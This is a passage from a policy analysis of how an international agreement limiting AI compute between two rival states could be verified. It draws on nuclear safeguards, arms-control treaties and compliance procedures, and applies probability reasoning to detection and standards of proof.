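Suppose satellite images have a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, purchase records 40 percent, and insiders 30 percent. If the three methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

In practice, a government that is careful about one kind of evidence will probably be careful about the others. Imagine that half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful. Against a careless project, the methods have chances of 80, 65 and 50 percent. Against a careful one, they have 20, 15 and 10 percent. The averages are still 50, 40 and 30 percent, but the combined chance is now lower:

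- careless project: 1 − (0.2 × 0.35 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97
- careful project: 1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9) ≈ 0.39
- average of the two: 0.68

The overall chance of detection falls from 79 to 68 percent, and the chance of detecting the careful project, which should worry A most, is only 39 percent. If the two weaker methods found only sites that satellites would also find, the combined chance would be no better than 50 percent.

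To limit such overlap, A could follow Koopmanschap and Barten in pairing satellite images with electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Images of the same roof from a second satellite would add much less than those records.

### Whether intelligence agencies would find a large project anyway

Some analysts think a large secret project would have little chance of staying hidden. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal on AI. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of these chips are in enormous data centres, and the governments would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and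 TSMC.

The group also estimated how much AI compute China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, if China began preparing a year before the deal. The estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence. It comes from a model that assumes competent American enforcement, not from a test of any search method. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

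Sceptics point out that governments often misjudge their rivals' technology. They were mainly responding to the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten sabotage to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence. Deterrence of this kind requires each state to see how far its rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of surprises.

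These examples show that it is hard to measure a rival's progress, which is a different problem from finding its buildings. DeepSeek was a known company, and the surprise was how much it achieved with its chips. An agency could miss a breakthrough like that and still notice a 100-megawatt facility.

Smuggling is better evidence for the sceptics. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. Indictments and press reports account for a little under half of that. The rest, roughly 1.6 percent, never became public and is slightly more than the top of Plan A's range. But Epoch AI based its assumption about undetected smuggling partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and intelligence agencies may know about shipments that prosecutors have never mentioned. A deal in which China helped to trace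 the chips would also be harder to evade than export controls that China opposes.

Even if Plan A's estimate is right, the missing chips could be used to break a strict rule. The top of its range is 1.4 percent of 20.2 million chips, or about 283,000. If each performed like an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. About 20,000 chips, the bottom of the range, would need 143 days.

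Plan A's supporters reply that the deal doesn't have to make secret projects impossible, as long as they can't catch up. In their scenario, the permitted projects keep adding compute while the deal holds back algorithmic progress. A secret project might obtain the permitted projects' algorithms, but it couldn't copy their chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, likewise say a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. This is a reasonable defence of a deal that lets lawful developers stay ahead, but it doesn't work for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because lawful developers would have to stop at that limit and 20,000 hidden chips could pass it in a day and a half.

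## What nuclear safeguards do and do not teach

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements take the IAEA as their model. Its inspectors have spent more than fifty years counting nuclear material, monitoring it between visits and looking for what governments left out of their declarations. They have done nearly all of this in states that promised not to build nuclear weapons at all. A and B would instead be promising to limit a technology that both already have and mean to keep using.

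### A year under safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state declares its material and describes each facility, including its layout and how material moves through it. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

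The operator of each plant then keeps accounts of everything that enters and leaves, and regularly measures what is there. The gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − measured final stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kg, adds 800 kg and ships 790 kg. The books show 110 kg, but the operator measures 107:

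(100 + 800 − 790) − 107 = 3 kg

A 3 kg gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has stolen plutonium. The plutonium is in liquids and powders, some of it sticks to the pipes, and no instrument is exact. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent for this kind of plant, which is about 8 kg here, so a gap of this size is ordinary.

The IAEA also calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant of this size with no plutonium missing triggered it only 5 percent of the time, they would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 26 percent of the time. A large commercial plant can handle ten times as much plutonium as this one, which makes a loss of 8 kg even harder to detect.

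Inspectors therefore don't rely on accounts alone. They seal containers and put cameras in storage halls to show whether anyone has moved material since it was last measured, so that they don't have to measure it all again. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send these swipe samples to laboratories, where a few microscopic particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared.

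How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into bomb parts. The IAEA's timeliness goals set how soon it should detect the loss of a significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
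| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals balance warning time against the cost of inspections. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon's components about three weeks before the one-month deadline, but would still need to assemble them.

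About once a year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with evidence that the state doesn't control.

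### What the inspectorate costs

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, verified more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency had around 275 inspectors in about 2019.

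Nuclear safeguards are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, which is 39 percent of the agency's operating budget and roughly the price of 6,000 H100s. Verification received €131 million in 2014 (IAEA, 2015), so its budget has grown by 31 percent in twelve years, before adjusting for inflation. Member states rejected even an increase to match inflation for 2026.

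Some of the money also arrives late. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the contributions due for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary republished by nuclear-news, says that the United States and China together owe about 45 percent of the annual budget and increasingly pay late. An AI inspectorate with the same funding rules would depend for much of its money on the two governments it most needed to inspect. It would be safer to collect several years' contributions in advance or to charge a fee on each new chip.

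### Iraq and the limits of a correct declaration

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors access to any site. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had built undeclared plants to enrich uranium and had been working on a bomb. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

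Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors hadn't visited. Their legal mandate covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice they checked only the material Iraq had declared, at the locations it had listed.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, which was under safeguards, and make a bomb before the IAEA could stop it. Inspectors visited about every six months and conversion would have taken weeks, so Iraq had a real chance of removing the material unnoticed, but the war ended the attempt.

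In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. States that accept a protocol must report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can also enter additional places within 24 hours, or as little as two hours in some cases, which is known as complementary access. Such visits made up 183 of the 3,011 checks in the field in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

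The protocol is voluntary, and it affects how much the IAEA is willing to conclude about a state. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad's summary of the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 138. For the other 63, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether any material was undeclared. The IAEA thus gives its strongest assurance for 41 percent of the states with comprehensive agreements, more than three decades after the discoveries in Iraq.

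### North Korea and the refused inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors took swipe samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and analysed the plutonium and the waste. One form of plutonium decays steadily into the element americium, so the ratio between them shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had handed over.

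The inspectors knew that North Korea's declaration was false, but they couldn't tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon that probably held undeclared waste, and samples from them could have settled the question. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which its agreements allow when a state's ordinary reports and inspections leave doubts. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council.

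The technical system worked extremely well. Within months, inspectors caught a false account from traces of work done years earlier. But the right to a special inspection was of little use once the state refused to allow one. Drafters of an AI agreement can partly address this by specifying how long a state has to admit inspectors, what it may offer instead, and what other members may assume if it does neither.

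### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec's study examines 24 IAEA tools individually instead of asking whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". It discusses three in detail and rates how useful each could be in the near term. A public database of AI developments, modelled on one the IAEA keeps, rates "high" because researchers could build it without government permission. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, company announcements and scientific papers, updates twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels. Epoch AI's map of data centres already does part of this job. Voluntary reporting by AI companies rates "medium" because it depends on their goodwill. A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre rates "low" because no organisation has the power to demand one.

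These ratings measure how easily someone could start on each tool, not how much the tool would prove. The database is the easiest to build but the least able to catch B. A would most need the inventory, which is the hardest to obtain. The table below shows whether each main element of safeguards would work for AI if A and B had agreed to it.

| Safeguards element | AI counterpart | Does it transfer? |
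|---|---|---|
| Material accounts | Register of chips | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Sealed racks and cameras in data halls | With changes |
| Challenge access | Short-notice visits to suspect sites | With changes |
| Swipe samples | No reliable trace of past computation | No |
| Significant quantity | Enough chips to break the cap between visits | With changes |
| Peaceful benefits in return for inspection | Chips or access to models | With changes, but hardly for the United States and China |

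Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. The IAEA expects some discrepancy in powders and liquids, but for items that an operator can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero and any gap needs an explanation. Chips can also be counted, so an inspector who finds 99,999 of 100,000 knows that one is missing and can ask for it by serial number.

Counting chips proves less than counting plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for about one bomb and can be used only once, while B's 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every 100 days for as long as they lasted. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself. The IAEA counts centrifuges, but it also measures what goes into the plant and what comes out. The equivalent for AI is network taps and recomputation, which researchers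 have yet to try at full scale.

Seals have the same problem. An intact seal on a drum of plutonium shows that nobody has used the contents, but B can run a forbidden job on a sealed rack without touching the seal. Sealing therefore works fully only for chips that B has switched off. For chips in use, seals and cameras show that the chips haven't moved. That still helps, because inspectors who lose sight of a stock may have to count it again. The IAEA has lost sight of the stocks at the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

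Short-notice access would let A's inspectors find undeclared hardware, since B can't empty a hall of 29,000 chips in 24 hours without someone noticing. It would be much less useful for finding out what the chips had been doing, because B could stop a job and erase the chips' memory in minutes, before the inspectors arrived. An agreement would need to forbid B from switching off or wiping equipment once inspectors had announced a visit, and sensors would already have to be in place to show whether B complied.

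AI inspectors have no good substitute for the swipe samples used in nuclear inspections. Uranium particles can stay in a building for years, often despite cleaning, whereas a finished computation leaves no such physical residue. Logs and stored copies of a model can reveal past work, but B can delete them. Shavit proposed having each chip save snapshots as it runs to provide the missing evidence. This works only on chips that already have the feature, so it wouldn't help inspectors who arrive at an undeclared site, as they did in Iraq.

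An AI agreement can define a significant quantity of chips, but it would have to lower that number each time algorithms improved. If inspectors visited every 30 days, the number would be about 96,000 H100s under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, enough to finish a forbidden run between two visits, and about 960 under a cap of 10^24. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium is also a judgement, and some specialists consider it too high, but it rests on physics and the agency has used it for decades.

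### Inspection in return for benefits

The NPT offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA expects to have €129.1 million for such projects in 2026, including work on cancer treatment and farming. Krawec suggests studying whether AI could support a similar programme.

A supplier of nuclear fuel keeps some influence after the deal because a reactor needs more fuel every year or two. A country that receives an AI model as a file can keep using it after expelling the inspectors. The benefit of joining an AI agreement should therefore be something that members have to keep receiving, such as access to a model over the internet, spare parts or new chips. Even this benefit loses value if a country can download a free model that is nearly as good. And a benefit that other members can cut off creates the dependence that many governments already complain about.

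### Why critics reject the comparison

Krawec notes that people often dismiss an IAEA for AI as unworkable because of differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. She cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. She replies that these objections concern the organisation as a whole and do not rule out borrowing individual tools. This is partly right, but some of the differences affect the tools as well.

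The most damaging difference between nuclear material and AI models is that anyone with access to a model can copy it. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant's accounts may show the loss, but if a thief copies B's model, B still has the model and its records show nothing missing. A thief could copy a model with a trillion parameters over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in 27 minutes. After that, a state can regulate the chips that run the copy, but no inspector can account for the copies. An agreement modelled on safeguards therefore has to rely mainly on controls applied before training finishes.

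AI chips are also used overwhelmingly for ordinary purposes. Civilian industry needs very little highly enriched uranium, so a state that acquires 25 kg of it is likely to be questioned about it, but a company that buys 25,000 AI chips is probably using them to run a chatbot or a shopping site. Inspectors therefore can't treat possession of chips as suspicious and have to examine how they are used, which risks exposing commercial secrets.

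The number of sites to inspect would be manageable under some rules. The IAEA covers more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023 is of the same order, even if it was too low. But they also estimate 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which would require 2,000 to 6,000 inspectors at the IAEA's ratio of about five locations per inspector. The comparison with nuclear safeguards is therefore much better for an agreement with a high compute cap than for one that requires finding a few hundred chips.

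Private companies build and own the leading AI systems. In the nuclear industry, a national authority normally licenses every plant, keeps the country's accounts of nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA, so inspectors start from records that a government has already checked. Few governments have any such authority for AI chips. A treaty could require each member to create one, but its inspectors would have little to verify until members did so. A and B could start building their national registers before they agree on anything else.

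Finally, AI changes faster than nuclear safeguards have ever had to. The IAEA took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Model Additional Protocol, and 44 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no additional protocol in force in 2025. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a job that needs 29,000 H100s would need about 40 after six years. That rate can't be relied on to last that long, but even three years of it would leave a slow inspectorate looking for sites that satellites can't recognise. An AI agreement couldn't wait for each member to ratify every improvement, so it would need a technical body with the power to change inspection methods within agreed limits.

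### Inspection by invitation

The NPT doesn't require China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States to accept safeguards, because it recognises them as nuclear powers. Each has accepted some through a voluntary offer agreement. The state lists eligible facilities, the IAEA chooses which to inspect, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of the agreement. These offers were partly meant to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections wouldn't burden only their industries.

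The IAEA's conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states is correspondingly narrow. El Balad reported that, for 2025, the agency found that safeguarded nuclear material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow. The agency drew no conclusion about the states' other nuclear material, including that in their weapons.

If A and B copied this arrangement, B could list ten commercial data centres and let A choose two to inspect. B would leave the large building in A's satellite photographs off the list, and it could remove chips from the listed sites after giving notice. The inspections would probably only confirm A's belief that some of B's chips were serving customers.

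Although the IAEA has half a century of experience, it has never had to determine whether the United States or China is keeping a promise to limit its most powerful technology. Its record shows that inspectors can monitor Japan's or Brazil's nuclear industry in great detail, but it can't show that a great power would admit the same inspectors to a site it considered essential to its security.

Even comprehensive agreements allow one military exception. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a use that its treaties don't forbid, such as powering a submarine, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. No state has used this exception yet, though Australia and Brazil have been discussing submarine arrangements with the agency. A similar exception in an AI agreement would matter immediately, because B could use the same chips for a permitted military purpose and a forbidden training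 run.

### Arms control between equals

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer to the case of A and B. Each party already had the weapons, accepted the same limits as the other, and sent its own inspectors. The Security Council had no part in routine verification.

The negotiators of the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements also chose limits that each side could observe. They limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but couldn't show how many missiles were in storage. Similarly, a limit on the number of chips is easier to check than a limit on AI capabilities.

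Later treaties opened sites to inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty allowed the Votkinsk factory to make a missile that looked like a banned one from the outside, so the Americans monitored the exits and could X-ray large containers to tell the two apart. A similar team outside a chip packaging plant could check shipments against a register without entering the production area.

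New START, which took effect in 2011, gave each long-range missile a unique identifier and had the United States and Russia exchange data twice a year. During visits, inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while covers hid their design. This managed access between the two states with the most to hide is the best evidence that rivals can verify a count without revealing the design of what is counted.

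However, arms control could tolerate small errors that a strict AI agreement can't. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia had hidden 15 more, about 1 percent, the United States could still have retaliated with hundreds. If B hides 1 percent of a million H100s, those 10,000 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. They would need 290 days to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which gives A a reasonable chance to find them. Missiles are also government property built for one purpose, so inspectors never had to examine a private company's customers.

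Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. An AI agreement could still copy the treaty's procedures, but its history shows how quickly two powers can lose access they spent decades negotiating. China has never accepted treaty limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal or let American inspectors into its nuclear bases, so the United States and China would have no such nuclear arrangement of their own to build on for AI.

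Argentina and Brazil combined the two models on a smaller scale. Both had run nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards until, in 1991, they set up a joint agency under which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. They then brought in the IAEA to draw its own conclusions. This was an easier case than the United States and China, because neither country had nuclear weapons to protect and relations had already improved, but the arrangement still gave each country first-hand evidence about its rival and gave other countries an independent assessment of both.

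The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar structure on a global scale. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council and each keep their own means of verification, while a technical body coordinated checks among all the members. That looks like the better division of labour, with the veto holders inspecting each other and methods borrowed from the IAEA used for the many states that have fewer chips and no power to block the rules. It would also revive the oldest grievance against the NPT, because those states would accept inspections under rules that the strongest members could change.

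## Deciding that a state has broken the agreement

Inspectors can establish that B's records don't match what the inspectors' equipment measured. This technical finding isn't enough for a legal ruling that B has broken the agreement, because the mismatch may have an innocent cause or the rules may allow what B did.

Suppose state A's network taps record 40 hours of heavy traffic among 4,000 H100s in state B's data centre, and B has declared no job that explains it. B may be secretly training a model. The taps' clock may have failed and recorded the wrong time for traffic from a declared job. Or B's army may have borrowed the chips for a permitted task that it refuses to describe. Someone with the authority to rule has to decide which of these happened.

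### From a query to a ruling

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out an unusually detailed procedure for resolving doubts about compliance. A member that doubts another can ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected members. The accused state has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the accuser can ask again, and the Council can have experts examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the parties.

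The deadline ensures that a state replies, but the reply may not address the questions. In 2021, 45 members put four questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the UK government (2021) complained that the response did not try to answer them. Five European governments sent Russia another request in March 2026. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied within eight days and that France wrote to the Council again in May. Western governments say a frog toxin killed Navalny in prison. According to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*, Russia denies this and also argues that the convention doesn't cover the toxin. The second argument is weak because the convention covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. Still, it shows how a state can contest the legal finding whatever the laboratories report.

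An accuser can also request a challenge inspection without going through these steps. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three quarters of all its members, 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If A and B both sat on the Council, the inspection would go ahead if nine of the other 39 members declined to stop it.

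After the inspection, the inspectors report the facts and how much access they had, and the Council decides whether the state broke the convention. That decision needs 28 votes, two thirds of all members, so it is much easier to start an inspection than to get a ruling against the state.

Nobody has tested this in practice. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says members have instead asked for special missions, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state claim innocence. The OPCW's Executive Council can also consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. Disuse has left many members unprepared. By May 2025, 51 had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not told the organisation which radio frequencies its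 teams could use. An AI agreement could avoid such disuse by giving each party a few challenge inspections a year to use as it liked, so that requesting one would not amount to a grave accusation.

### How the IAEA found against Iran

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets out the agency's procedure for handling non-compliance. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it tells the state to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, and no member has a veto. Findings of non-compliance are rare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament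 and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2022), counted six cases up to that year.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, Reuters reported. China and Russia voted against the resolution but could not block it. The inspectors had spent years asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the BBC, the resolution said that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself a breach, and that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board therefore didn't have to prove that Iran had diverted any.

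Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Reporting Iran to the Security Council required another resolution, which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran called the resolution political and, according to *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (bne IntelliNews, 2026), also rejected its legal basis.

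A small change to the voting rule would have defeated both resolutions. If the Board had needed two thirds of all its members, as the chemical weapons Council does, the threshold would have been 24 votes, and the later resolution would have fallen one vote short.

### Who should make the ruling

| Who rules | Who can block a ruling | Likely speed | Would B accept losing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Nobody by voting, but B can withhold access | Days or weeks | Perhaps on measurements, probably not on guilt |
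| Elected board | Half of those voting, or fewer under a two-thirds rule | Weeks to years | Unlikely if A's allies hold many seats |
| All parties, by two thirds | Just over a third of those voting | Months | Slightly more likely, though votes may follow alliances |
| Court or arbitrators | B, unless it has accepted their authority in advance | Usually years | Unlikely on a vital security matter |
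| Bilateral commission | Either A or B | Can meet within weeks but may never decide | Yes, because it must agree first |

A secretariat is the best choice for establishing facts. The IAEA Statute forbids the agency's staff to take instructions from governments, which makes their measurements more credible. If the same staff also decided whether a state had broken the agreement, governments would have more reason to put pressure on them or keep them out.

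Courts are the most independent but have a poor record with great powers. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua over American support for armed rebels. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea that had taken more than three years to reach. Judges would be more useful for settling what a rule means before any state is accused of breaking it, for instance whether a compute cap covers post-training.

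If the United States and China both had to approve a finding in the executive council that Scher and colleagues propose, either could block a finding against itself. A more realistic design would have the secretariat publish its facts by a fixed date, without a vote. An elected board could then rule on other states by majority, while the United States and China each decided what the facts meant for their obligations to each other. Neither country could suppress the evidence, although there would be no common verdict on either of them.

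### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

Washington and Moscow had a commission to discuss compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it failed to settle their most serious dispute. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729.

The American case depended on combining two kinds of missile test, as Coats explained in November 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Either test might have been legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia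 had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range, provided that both tests used the same missile.

The Diplomat (2018) noted that proving Russia's violation would presumably require intercepted telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Publishing the intercepts could show Russia how to prevent them. The United States withheld even the missile's Russian name until late 2017, and Coats complained that Russia kept demanding details to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. An innocent state would also have asked for details, since it can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen.

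The United States showed more of its evidence to its allies. The Dutch government said it had independently confirmed the violation, and German intelligence called the American evidence "convincing", according to the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). This was stronger support than an American statement alone, but both countries are in the same military alliance as the United States.

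US and Russian experts met five times between 2014 and 2018, including two sessions of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, according to the US State Department (2018). In December 2018 Russia insisted that any inspections take place in both countries, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. A month later Russia displayed the missile, gave its range as 480 km and said that none of its tests of surface-to-surface missiles at the site had exceeded the treaty's limit. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) argued that the United States now had to say exactly where Russia was wrong. No neutral body had ruled on the evidence when the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

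In October 2025 a military source said that a 9M729 fired by Russia had flown more than 1,200 km before hitting Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). If true, this supports the American case, although Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended.

### What one alarm proves

Even evidence that everyone can see may prove less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that B is cheating before any alarm. A test catches 80 percent of violations but also raises an alarm in 10 percent of innocent cases. In 1,000 such cases, 50 states would be cheating and 40 of them would trigger the alarm. So would 95 of the 950 innocent states. The chance that a state with an alarm is guilty is therefore:

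40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag 32 of the 40 guilty states and about 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. The chance that a state flagged by both tests is guilty rises to 32 / 41.5, or 77 percent. If the second test finds nothing, the chance of guilt falls to 9 percent.

A second test adds less if it can go wrong for the same reason as the first, for example because two taps share a faulty clock. If half of the innocent states that failed the first test also failed the second, the chance of guilt after two alarms would be only 40 percent.

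Governments will also disagree about how likely B was to cheat in the first place. The table applies the same tests to three starting beliefs.

| Chance of cheating before the tests | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (B's ally) | 7% | 39% | 84% |
| 5 percent (a neutral state) | 30% | 77% | 96% |
| 20 percent (A) | 67% | 94% | 99% |

After two alarms, A is nearly certain that B has broken the agreement, while B's ally still thinks B is probably innocent, even if both reason correctly from the same evidence. A third independent test would bring their estimates much closer together, which is a strong reason to build several kinds of monitoring before a dispute begins.

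### How much proof each step needs

The right standard of proof depends on the harm each mistake would do. If F is the harm from acting against an innocent state and M is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, acting is worthwhile when the chance of guilt exceeds:

F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary inspection does a tenth as much harm as a missed violation, A should inspect when the chance of guilt is above 9 percent, and one alarm is enough to reach that level. If wrongful sanctions would do four times as much harm as a missed violation, A should impose them only when the chance of guilt is above 80 percent, and two alarms leave it slightly below that. A single standard for every step would be either too high for inspections or too low for sanctions.

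Waiting for more proof also gives B time to reach the compute cap. The 4,000 chips would need about two years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, so A could safely allow 10 days for an explanation. With a cap of 10^24, they would need only a week, so B would have to pause the chips as soon as the alarm sounded. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a 10-day pause would cost about $1.9 million. The agreement could compensate B if it was innocent, and B would find it easier to accept a pause that carried no finding of guilt.

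### What to settle before the first dispute

An agreement with a cap of 10^26 FLOP might use a timetable like this one, with different deadlines for a stricter cap.

| Step | Deadline after the alarm | If B doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| B preserves all logs and stored data | Immediately | Destroying them is a breach |
| B explains the traffic | Day 3 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Inspectors get access or an adequate alternative | Day 7 | Refusing both is a breach |
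| The secretariat publishes its facts | Day 20 | It lists what B withheld |
| The authorised body rules | Day 30 | It rules on the evidence it has |

In the traffic case, inspectors would first look for a fault by comparing the taps with the power sensors and running a known job through the same equipment. If the traffic was real, B would have to produce the records needed to rerun the computation. If B claimed a military secret, the agreed alternative could be a test in the mutually verified data centre that revealed only whether the job had trained a model.

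If B refused even that, the agreement could count the whole block as training. At 40 percent utilisation, 4,000 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in 40 hours, which is 0.2 percent of a 10^26 cap but almost a quarter of a 10^24 one. Under the higher cap, B could keep an occasional secret and use up little of its allowance. The agreement would have to add all such blocks to one running total, because otherwise B could hide a large training run by splitting it into small blocks and claiming that each was secret.

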